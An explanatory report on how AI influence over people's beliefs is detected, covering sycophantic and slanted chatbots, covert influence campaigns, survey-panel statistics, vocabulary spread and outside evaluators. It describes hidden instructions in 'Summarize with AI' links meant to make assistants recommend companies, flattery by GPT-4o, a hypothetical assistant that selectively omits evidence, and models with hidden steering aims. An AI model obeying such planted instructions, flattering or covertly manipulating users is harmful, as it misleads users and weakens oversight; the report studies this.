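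This observation comes from clinicians and isn't based on a count. It may overstate how often families notice, because someone whose relatives are worried is more likely to see a doctor. Social isolation is also common in the histories of those affected, so the people most at risk may have the fewest others around to notice. Morrin and colleagues say that no epidemiological or surveillance studies exist, and they give no typical time between the start of the drift and its discovery.

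It is even harder to establish whether the chatbot caused the change. Heavy chatbot use often seems to come before the stronger conviction, but it could be an early symptom of an illness that was developing anyway. Morrin and colleagues think the chatbot in most cases triggered the change, prolonged it or formed part of its background, but was not its only cause. They advise clinicians to ask relatives for their account, compare the timing of symptoms with the intensity of use, and record what happens if the person stops using the chatbot for a while. Convictions weaken in some people who stop but not in others, and even a clear improvement would be ambiguous, because someone who stops may also start sleeping again and seeing friends.

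Families probably wouldn't notice political drift so readily. A man who gradually comes to think that AI systems should make most government decisions still sleeps and goes to work as usual. His wife might hear a new opinion now and then and find it reasonable, particularly if she gets her news from the same assistant.

### Front organisations and hidden instructions

People using AI as a tool ran the best-documented covert campaigns of 2026. In October, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Iranian group had invented seven journalists and pitched their articles to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, the earliest in July 2025. The campaign therefore ran for about 15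 months before OpenAI exposed it, and during that time editors read its articles closely enough to accept them.

The Russian group ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. It hired local people who, as far as OpenAI can tell, did their research in good faith without knowing whom they worked for. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. By their own account, in May 2026 they posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.

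The Russian operators gave themselves away mostly through internal reports. Writing these reports to a superior was their main use of ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports linked activities that, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), had not previously been attributed to Russia. Some of the group's fakes had already drawn fact-checks and official denials, so people had noticed that particular claims were false but not that they belonged to one campaign.

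Nobody knows how many minds either campaign changed. The Russian operators reported successes to their superior, but OpenAI warns that they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are good evidence of their aims but not of their results. AI's role was modest. The center's local staff seem to have written much of what it published, and OpenAI remarked that both operations closely resembled those from before AI.

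In another 2026 case, the target was the AI assistant itself. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant and asks it to summarise the page. Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 instructions hidden in these links by 31 companies, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first (Microsoft, 2026). If this works, one click could lead to a slanted recommendation much later, from an assistant the visitor has no particular reason to doubt. A specialist can read the instructions in the web address behind the button, but an ordinary visitor wouldn't think to look there. The findings show that companies are trying this, but not how many purchases it has changed.

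### What gave the influence away

| Case | Who raised the alarm | What gave it away | Time until it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accounts on Reddit | The researchers responsible | Planned disclosure | 5 to 6 months after the first comments |
| GPT-4o | Users, then OpenAI | Extreme flattery | Days |
| Grok | Users | Political answers to unrelated questions | Hours |
| Drift in chatbot users | Often family or colleagues | Changes in behaviour | Unknown |
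| Iranian fake journalists | OpenAI | Activity on ChatGPT accounts | About 15 months after the first known article |

In most of the cases in the table, users caught abrupt, public changes, while outsiders or confessions revealed gradual or private ones. The Reddit experiment fits this pattern less well. Its comments were public for months and each contained its full argument, yet no user is known to have exposed them.

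A better explanation may be that people noticed when they had something to compare with. ChatGPT's users remembered how it had answered a few days earlier, and Grok's users knew what an answer about baseball should look like. Relatives of people whose convictions were drifting remembered what those people used to be like. But Reddit users who got a good reply from a stranger, and editors who received a competent article from an unknown freelancer, had no earlier impression of the writer to compare it with.

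AI influence is probably also easier to notice when it is done badly. Of the two chatbots that users caught, one praised terrible ideas and the other couldn't stay on the subject. The Reddit comments and the Iranian articles were good enough to pass as genuine. A more capable system would presumably make fewer of the mistakes that people have relied on so far, so the quick detections of 2025 offer little reassurance about later systems.

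The speed of the response also depended on how much the companies wanted to fix the problem. OpenAI hadn't wanted a model that flattered users, and xAI disowned the change to Grok, so both had reason to find the cause and remove it. If a company had introduced a slant on purpose, users might still have noticed something odd, but the people best able to explain it would have had a motive to keep quiet.

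### Why caught cases cannot give a detection rate

All of these cases are known because somebody caught them or those responsible admitted to them. We can't work out from them what share of AI influence people detect, because we don't know how many cases went unnoticed. If people detected ten campaigns and missed two, the detection rate would be 83 per cent, but if they missed 990, it would be 1 per cent.

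The average delay among known cases, especially recent ones, is probably too short for a similar reason. A list drawn up in December 2026 can include a campaign that began in January 2026 and took three days to discover, but not one that began then and will take three years.

The list is also skewed towards cases the detectors can see. OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and it could do so because the operators used its models. A group that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers leaves no account for OpenAI to inspect. Similarly, clinicians seldom meet people whose convictions have shifted without disrupting their lives.

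None of this is evidence that many hidden cases exist. People who believe that most AI influence goes unnoticed have no more data on the undetected cases than people who believe that almost all of it is discovered. In a comment on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one reader wrote that Reddit was "basically 95% bots at this point". Someone who assumed this would have correctly identified all the Zurich accounts as bots, but would also have mistaken a great many people for bots.

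To estimate a detection rate, someone has to plant the influence and count how often it is noticed, as the researchers did with the slanted bookshop and the stealthy chatbot. The Zurich team in effect did this too, without anybody's consent. Reddit stopped 21 of their 34 accounts (62 per cent) within two weeks, and as far as anyone knows, users exposed none of the other 13. These are measured rates, but only for one forum over a few months, with the models of 2024. The 62 per cent may also reflect Reddit's ability to spot suspicious new accounts more than anyone's ability to spot persuasion.

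## Could a population detect what its members miss?

The man in the earlier example, whose support for a policy rose by 0.1 points a week, would need about a year of careful records to notice the drift. A survey panel, which asks the same people the same questions repeatedly, could reveal the same drift in a population much sooner. Each week some members are in a better mood than usual and others in a worse one, so most of this random variation cancels out in the average.

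### What 1,000 people can reveal

Suppose 1,000 people like him rate their support every week, each with the same drift and the same random variation (a standard deviation of 5 points).

For him alone, the difference between two weeks' ratings had a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. The average difference across the panel varies much less. Its standard error, the typical distance between a sample average and the true value, is

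7.1 / √1,000 ≈ 0.22 points.

Researchers usually take a change seriously when it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, because chance alone produces a change that large only one time in 20. Here the threshold is 0.44 points. The drift is 0.4 points after four weeks and 0.5 after five, so it passes the threshold by week 5.

This assumes that one person's random variation is independent of another's. But a scandal or a recession moves many people's answers at once, and averaging cannot remove a movement they all share. Suppose the news also shifts everyone's rating by the same random amount each week, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The news alone then gives the difference between two weeks a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. The threshold rises to about 5.6 points, which the drift takes 56 weeks to reach, even with a panel of a million. Fitting a line through all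 the weekly averages would cut the time needed to about half a year.

Researchers can remove the shared movement with a control group. Suppose they also follow 1,000 people who see the same news but have no contact with the AI influence. The news moves both groups' averages equally, so its effect cancels when the researchers subtract one group's change from the other's. Only random variation remains, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.22² + 0.22²), or 0.32 points. The threshold is now 0.62 points, and the drift passes it in week 7.

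| Design | Standard error | Drift passes the threshold | 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, no shared movement | 0.22 points | Week 5 | Week 7 |
| 1,000 people, news moves everyone | 2.84 points | Week 56 | Week 80 |
| 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed people | 0.32 points | Week 7 | Week 9 |

The last column is included because a drift equal to the threshold has about an even chance of being measured below it. Researchers would have to wait a little longer to be fairly sure of detecting the drift.

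The control group matters even more if the news has lasting effects. The example assumes that the effect of each week's news is gone by the next. If the effects were permanent, the shared movements would accumulate, and a panel without a control group would need about 30 years to distinguish the drift from them. A panel with a control group would still need only seven weeks.

The eight-week experiment on basic income came close to this design. Velez and colleagues had 2,328 to 2,668 answers to compare each week, and their two control groups, which used identical chatbots until the final survey, differed by only 0.009 standard deviations. The standard error of their main result is equivalent to about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, twice the figure in the calculation, because real answers vary more than the example assumes. At that precision, a drift as slow as the example's 0.1 points a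 week would take about three months to stand out, so the experiment was too short to rule it out.

### Finding people to compare with

Outside an experiment, a good control group is hard to find because so many people use AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites a figure of 1 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone.

With only 50 suitable non-users in its control group, the panel would still detect the drift by week 21. But people who avoid AI differ from people who use it, and those differences could cause a false alarm. Suppose non-users distrust technology and are turning against automation by 0.1 points a week for reasons of their own, while users' views stay the same. The gap between the groups would grow exactly as if AI were persuading the users, and enlarging the panel would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion. They could match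 users and non-users by age, education and politics, but not by differences they hadn't thought to measure.

AI also influences non-users indirectly, through articles that journalists wrote with AI and conversations with friends who use it. If non-users picked up half of the users' drift this way, the gap would grow by 0.05 points a week, and detection would take 13 weeks instead of seven. If they picked up all of it, there would be no gap, even though everybody had moved. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this lack of external reference points.

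Researchers could get around the first problem by paying a random half of a group of volunteers to give up chatbots for several months. Because the split is random, the two halves should otherwise be alike. If AI is still shifting people's views, the views of those who keep using it should diverge from the views of those who stopped. But the experiment starts from people's present views, so it could miss a drift that had already ended. It also would not remove the AI influence that reaches people through friends and the media.

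### Beliefs that surveys miss

A panel can only track changes in opinion on questions it has asked from the beginning. If someone suspects in 2030 that the public has become more willing to let AI systems judge criminal cases, they will need answers from years earlier, which nobody can collect afterwards.

A panel could guard against this by asking about many things. If it asked 200 questions and used a threshold that chance alone crosses one time in 20, each comparison would produce about ten false alarms on average. A stricter threshold could keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5 per cent, but it would delay detection from week 7 to week 12. That delay is modest, so the statistics are less of an obstacle than thinking of the right questions and finding people willing to answer 200 of them.

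Experts may not know which effects to look for either. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences how AI advice would affect people leaning opposite ways on a decision. Because chatbots tend to agree with their users, 82.3 per cent expected the advice to drive these people further apart.

In one experiment, 1,500 people each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much of it to share. They said which way they leaned, then decided either alone or after talking to an AI system. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but the conversations still brought the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations.

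A survey that reported only the average could miss a change like this. If one half of a population moves from 30 to 40 and the other half from 70 to 60, the average stays at 50. Conlon and Schwardmann saw the change because they had recorded each person's leaning beforehand.

AI systems could also push people apart without moving the average. In the experiment on basic income, the chatbot argued against each person's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Velez and colleagues knew which way it had pushed each person, so they could measure movement in that direction. They estimated a shift of 0.057 standard deviations among opponents and 0.022 among supporters. In a poll of overall support, these shifts would have partly cancelled out.

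A panel that follows the same individuals can detect drift even when opposite changes cancel out in the average. Suppose half of the users drift up by 0.1 points a week and the other half drift down by as much. The average stays the same, but individual users' changes vary more than those in the control group. Without drift, the variance of these changes (the square of their standard deviation) is 50, and after k weeks the drift adds (0.1k)² to it. With 1,000 people in each group, the extra variance would become detectable at about week 25. Ordinary opinion polls cannot measure how much each person has changed, because they question different people each time.

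### Words that spread from chatbots

Linguists and computer scientists have already detected one change of this kind, in the words people use. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast", unusually often. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, later expanded) tested whether people had started to use these words more in conversation.

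The researchers chose speech because a writer can paste in chatbot text containing "delve" without adopting the word. They collected podcasts from 2017 to 2026 and used software to remove episodes with only one speaker or speech that sounded scripted, which left 824,634 episodes. To find out which words ChatGPT uses more than people do, they had GPT models edit thousands of human-written texts and compared the vocabulary before and after.

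The researchers had no group of podcasters untouched by ChatGPT, so they used a method called synthetic control. For "delve", they found a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and which ChatGPT did not particularly favour. They used this mix to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes than the synthetic control predicted (95 per cent interval, 22 to 63 per cent). Across all podcasts the rise was about 9 per cent, and in sports podcasts there was none. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all well before the real one, and found no such rise.

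They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two possible words for a thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time.

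Only 15 participants, or 3 per cent, noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary, and most of those put it down to regional or personal style. Researchers did not ask participants whether their own vocabulary had changed, but those who missed the chatbot's habit were very unlikely to attribute such a change to the chatbot. The researchers saw the chatbot's effect on participants' vocabulary clearly when they compared groups.

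As in the calculation, a panel's size and its comparison group matter here. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Words associated with AI rose moderately as a group, while their synonyms hardly changed overall. "Delve" became 47 per cent more common, close to the rise that Yakura and colleagues found, but the word is so rare that the increase in this smaller collection could have been due to chance.

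Anderson and colleagues do not attribute the increase to ChatGPT, because there is "no counterfactual", meaning no record of how people would have spoken without it. Many of the words were already becoming more common before 2022, and "align" may have risen because podcasters were discussing AI alignment. Yakura and colleagues make a stronger case for ChatGPT's influence by using a synthetic control and false release dates. They still cannot rule out that ChatGPT also affected their control words.

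An average over many communities can hide large differences between them. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, examined 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. The use of 56 words that AI overuses rose about 14 percent above its earlier trend, twice as much as the fastest-rising of 1,000 lists of ordinary words. The rise was about 29 percent on the third of sites where people edited their answers least, and there was no rise on the third where they edited most. Liu could not observe who had used AI, so some of the rise may come from answers that people copied from AI.

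#### What happened once people knew

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level the synthetic control predicted, by 15 per cent in science and technology episodes and by 35 per cent across episodes of all kinds. The word followed a similar path in scientific writing, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026).

The use of "delve" may have declined because people learned from the press and social media that it was a sign of AI writing and began to avoid it. If so, public recognition led people to undo an influence that few of them had noticed in themselves. But OpenAI changed its models at about the same time, and the newer ones use the word much less, so it is unclear how much of the decline was deliberate. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and have stayed more common, so any effect of publicity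 seems to have been mainly limited to "delve".

### Why a value is harder to track than a word

Podcasters leave dated recordings of their vocabulary, so researchers in 2026 could count the words they had used in 2017. Most people leave no such record of how much they value privacy or how far they trust a machine's judgement. Researchers could try to infer this from what people post online, but Anderson and colleagues point out that it is increasingly impossible to know whether a person wrote a given text. A rise in posts favouring a policy might reflect what people think or what their chatbots wrote for them.

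Words also make better controls than survey answers about values. Yakura and colleagues studied 3,535 words, and a change in how often people say "delve" has little effect on how often they say most other words. A survey has perhaps a few dozen questions about values, and the answers are connected. Someone who comes to trust AI doctors more may also change her mind about AI judges, so her view of one could not serve as a control for her view of the other.

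It is also easier to work out which way a chatbot pushes people's vocabulary than which way it pushes their values. Researchers can have it edit texts and see which words it adds, and it adds much the same words for everyone. For about 18 months, most users were also talking to a single model, GPT-3.5. People now use many models from several companies, which Yakura and colleagues expect to make attribution harder. Values add a further complication, because a chatbot may encourage one user's religious faith and another's doubts, depending on what each says.

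News events give people little reason to say "meticulous" more often, but support for regulating AI might rise because of chatbots, an accident or an election campaign. To attribute a rise to chatbots, researchers would have to rule out the other causes.

The synthetic control could perhaps be adapted to opinions. Researchers would look for questions on which the leading chatbots all lean the same way, and compare how public opinion changes on them with how it changes on questions where the chatbots are neutral but opinion used to follow a similar path. This would need surveys that go back well before 2022, and it would still miss any influence that differs from user to user.

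People might also resist a change in their values more than one in their vocabulary. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" makes no difference to anyone, so people have no reason to guard against it. Anderson and colleagues worry that AI's political and social leanings could "seep in" the same way its words do. The language studies show that unnoticed influence can reach a whole population, but not that it can change beliefs. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot did try to change beliefs, and the effect was small.

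### What AI companies could measure

AI companies have two advantages over outside researchers: they can see the conversations, and they can decide who gets which model.

A company could search its chat logs for slanted answers and count how many users had seen them. Velez and colleagues could do this because they ran the chatbot service. But logs are a poor guide to what users believe, because someone who reads a slanted answer, thanks the chatbot and leaves may or may not have been persuaded.

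Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, similarly distinguishes a model's behaviour from its effect on people. She works at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI. The most common tests of influence check whether a model refuses to manipulate people, or have it talk to a simulated user. These tests are easy to repeat, but they only measure the model's behaviour. Its effect on a person depends on who that person is, what they already thought and how long they have been talking to it. Gausen therefore regards randomised trials with human participants as the best evidence. Her team has run a month-long trial with 3,500 people on emotional attachment to AI.

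Companies could run much larger trials on their own users with a holdout, a randomly chosen group that keeps the old version of a product when everyone else gets the new one. If a company with a billion users kept one in a thousand on the old model, the holdout would contain a million people. If 1 per cent of them answered a survey, along with as many users of the new model, the standard error of the comparison would be about 0.1 points. If the difference between the models grew by 0.1 points a week, the company could detect it within two weeks.

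Random assignment to the holdout would make the two groups comparable, which users and abstainers are not. Companies already compare versions this way to see which one people prefer, as OpenAI did before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. To measure belief shifts, they would also have to ask people about their beliefs and keep the groups separate for months. There is no public sign that any company does this regularly.

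However, a holdout only compares one model with another. If both lean the same way, their users' views will drift together and the company will find no difference. To measure the effect of the shared slant, the company would have to give some users a model without it, or no model at all.

Users also have reasons to be wary of such trials. A company would have to ask people about their political and moral views and link the answers to their private conversations. A company that wanted to persuade its users could also use the results to choose the model that shifts opinion most, rather than least.

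### What outside evaluators examine

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, began to let outsiders examine their work from the inside. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

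None of these evaluators appears to be measuring what chatbots do to users' beliefs. The announced assessments concern how the models behave and whether the companies can control them:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the models and the company's safety practices |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model behaviour, alignment and safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the company's control of them |
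| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in a large training run, and the monitoring meant to catch it |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |

*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes Accenture's work for Anthropic, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the tasks of Goodfire and METR at OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He also quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", a focus that leaves out most of the conversations through which the public could be influenced.

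The closest work to this question is a planned review by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing, among other things, how well OpenAI's own tests detect manipulation. This could show whether OpenAI would catch a manipulative model before releasing it. But a model can shift people's views without doing anything those tests would classify as manipulation, and the review does not include surveys of users.

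The evaluators also depend on the companies for access and permission to publish. OpenAI can request that Transluce remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the arrangement much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

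Even when evaluators have closer access, the public may not see the evidence. METR's first report with such access at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If evaluators reported that a chatbot was changing people's political views, with similar evidence removed, the public would have to take much of the finding on trust.

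The models themselves may also be getting harder to oversee. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. That could be very useful for studying models' behaviour, because the company has test results and training records that outsiders have never seen. But it may have little to share about users' beliefs. Unless it has surveyed its users and kept a comparison group, its records contain no measurement of how their views have changed, and evaluators would have to run a trial themselves.

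## How could people tell manipulation from learning?

Suppose a survey panel finds that users of an AI assistant have become 10 points more favourable to letting AI systems decide claims for state benefits, and a control group shows that the assistant caused the shift. The assistant may have manipulated them, or it may have taught them, correctly, that the systems make fewer mistakes than the officials they would replace. The survey result would be the same either way, so researchers would still have to judge what kind of influence produced the shift.

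Manipulation would be fairly easy to identify if the assistant had lied, but it is harder to identify when the assistant says only true things and chooses which ones to include. Suppose there are ten sound findings about automated benefit decisions, five favourable and five unfavourable. Whenever a user asks, the assistant explains all the favourable findings and only the mildest of the unfavourable ones. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, so a rule against stating falsehoods would not stop this assistant. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early paper on AI persuasion, considers truthful AI as one defence among several and concludes that none would be airtight.

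### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. Their fuller wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), is that the target is not consciously aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. An open threat is therefore not manipulation, because someone who gives in to it knows why.

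One of their examples shows that people can manipulate you with true information. You love martinis, worry about your weight and plan to spend the evening drinking. Your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you decide not to drink. The articles are accurate, and you agree that you shouldn't drink. Your friends have still manipulated you under this definition, because you don't know that they planned it. If other friends waved martinis in front of you, they would be tempting you openly, which is not manipulation.

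The selective assistant would therefore be manipulative if its users didn't know about the selection. But every summary leaves things out, and users know that, so it is unclear what else they would have to know. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar objection when he asked whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work.

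Susser and colleagues reply that people can rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers assume that health officials put the warnings there to discourage smoking, and they are right. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the same warnings would be a hidden influence. Likewise, people assume that an assistant leaves things out to save them time. If it does so to change their minds, the influence is hidden, even if the answer is identical. To apply this test, users therefore have to find out why the assistant left things out, which they can't learn by reading its answers closely.

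Other philosophers object that manipulation need not be hidden. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, and most people call them manipulative. A companion chatbot that sulked whenever its user disagreed would be applying this kind of pressure openly. Susser and colleagues accept that such tactics fall outside their definition, since a person who recognises the pressure can take it into account when she decides. The book-shopping experiment gives some reason to doubt how much recognising the pressure helps, because labels and a warning had little effect on what people chose.

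### Bypassed judgement

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken strictly, this definition would cover very little besides subliminal messages and hypnosis, if they worked as well as people imagine. It would not cover the selective assistant, whose user reads real findings, weighs them and draws a sensible conclusion, even though the assistant controls which findings she sees.

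Some philosophers have revised the idea to cover such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning, rather than bypass it, so that she responds badly to the reasons she has. Robert Noggle holds that a person's beliefs, desires, emotions and attention can each fall short of an ideal. Attention does so when she dwells on what matters less. On Noggle's account, the assistant could leave its users with true beliefs and still manipulate them by distorting their sense of how the evidence is balanced.

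Noggle's original account also requires the manipulator to regard the result as faulty. It is hard to say whether an AI system meets that condition. Michael Klenk avoids the problem by treating manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it shows the person good reasons. A system trained to maximise approval or usage could easily fit this description. *Artificial Influence* mentions the worry that recommender systems, which choose what people see on sites like YouTube, might score better by making their users' tastes more extreme and so easier to predict. This could happen without anyone intending it, though it is unclear whether it does in practice.

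Klenk's version also allows a practical test, because an investigator can check whether the selection depends on the evidence without uncovering a motive. She could invent a benefits system and give the assistant ten findings about it, eight of them unfavourable, then repeat the test with a set in which eight of the ten are favourable. If the assistant recommended the system just as warmly both times, its advice would not depend on the evidence. An ordinary user can't run this test on a real question, because she doesn't know all the findings. A capable assistant might also recognise the test and behave better than usual.

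### Endorsing a belief after learning its origin

It might seem simpler to tell the person how she came to hold her view and ask whether she still accepts it. The philosopher John Christman has defended a related condition for autonomy, that people not feel alienated from an attitude when they reflect on how they acquired it.

In the benefits example, the woman would have to learn both that the assistant withheld four findings and what those findings were. If she learned only that it had withheld them, she might drop a view that the full evidence supports. If she read all ten findings and kept her view, the assistant's selection probably hadn't made much difference.

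But the influence may also have shaped her answer. If an assistant has made her trust AI judgement more, it has also made her more willing to approve of an AI forming her opinions. Likewise, the book shoppers who kept a promoted book after learning about the experiment may still have been under the influence of the persuasion. People can also reject a true belief because they resent how they got it. Endorsement is therefore better evidence of whether someone feels wronged than of whether she learned something. It also can't be used as a test until somebody has discovered where the belief came from.

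### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies to AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a regulator must also show that the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must show that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

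In one respect, the law goes further than the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. The ban also doesn't depend on human intent. The guidelines describe a system that learns manipulative techniques from the many examples in its training data.

The selective assistant comes close to what the guidelines call "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. But misdirection is illegal only if the remaining conditions also hold, and the assistant probably wouldn't meet the one requiring harm. The recital mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. A 10-point shift in opinion about benefit decisions is none of these, and changing an opinion doesn't yet amount to making a decision.

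Because the recital includes harms that accumulate over time, a lawyer could argue that years of slanted answers had led voters to accept a system that cost claimants money. She would have to show a plausible causal link between the answers, the votes and the losses. The European Commission also says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

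The EU AI Act does not ban what the European Commission's guidelines call "lawful persuasion". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* says a system is likely to qualify if it operates transparently, makes free and informed consent easier and follows the relevant laws. Regulators have yet to show where they would draw the line between lawful persuasion and manipulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's bans a year after they took effect in February 2025.

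### Comparing chatbots with citizens' deliberation

These tests all concern how an influence works. Researchers can also ask whether people end up with the views they would hold if they were well informed. Nobody can observe those views directly, but deliberative polls approximate them. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again.

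Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, used the results of four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting and the design of chatbots. The researchers then had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six leading models for about ten minutes. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a topic from the polls, and the rest talked about travel. The models were supposed to act as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade.

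Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues found this link for both national politics and the questions about chatbots, but found no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. So discussing the issue seems to have mattered, not just using a chatbot. About 44 per cent of those who discussed a poll topic said the conversation had changed their views.

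But the chatbots did not bring people's views closer together. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, the gap had hardly changed. Individual views became slightly more spread out, but not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, but their experiment did not test this.

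The result is mildly reassuring about ordinary chatbots. The comparison could also expose the selective assistant without anyone knowing its motives. If citizens who had studied all ten findings stayed evenly divided, while the assistant's users moved 10 points in favour, something would be wrong with the assistant's answers. However, there could be a link across dozens of proposals even if an assistant were strongly slanted on one or two, and those might be the only ones a company cares about. Hewitt and colleagues say differences that benefit the company behind a model would be especially concerning.

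They also advise against training models to match the polls. Two processes can move opinion in the same direction for different reasons, and a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than the poll did. The polls also depend on experts' choices about what goes into the briefing materials, and the poll results go out of date. A new poll in 2030 would no longer be an independent standard if the citizens had used the same assistants for years and the organisers had drafted the briefings with them.

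### Manipulative tactics and changed beliefs

A monitor could search conversations for manipulative tactics instead of studying where people's views end up. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tactics predict how far beliefs move. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps help.

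The researchers had some participants talk to a model with a hidden aim that served its owner, such as steering them towards paid products or making them emotionally dependent on it. Others talked to a model with a benign hidden aim, such as pointing out cheaper options, or to one with no hidden aim. Everyone rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

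The researchers then had GPT-4o grade the conversations using four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had no detectable relation to the size of the belief shift. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137 with it, far too weak to identify the people whose views had moved. Participants did not grade the conversations, so the study does not show whether they noticed the tactics.

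Part of the explanation may be that the belief ratings were noisy. They rose by 3.3 points on average, but the standard deviation of the changes was about 22 points. Still, the changes were partly predictable. Shen and colleagues gave four models a conversation and the person's first rating, then asked them to forecast the second. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Knowing the first rating probably helped, because someone who starts at 95 can hardly move up.

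A tool that flags manipulative wording could therefore miss conversations that change people's minds and flag others that change nothing. Such a tool would still be useful, since failed attempts at manipulation are worth knowing about. A large shift in belief is not a sign of manipulation either. A man who learns that his pension fund charges three times the usual fees may rightly change his mind about it completely in five minutes.

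### Six sources that share an origin

To apply any of these tests, people have to check an assistant's claims against something else, which the same AI system may also have shaped. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, six other sources back up the false claim about the politician's adviser, and all of them trace back to one AI system. One can roughly calculate how much evidence such sources provide.

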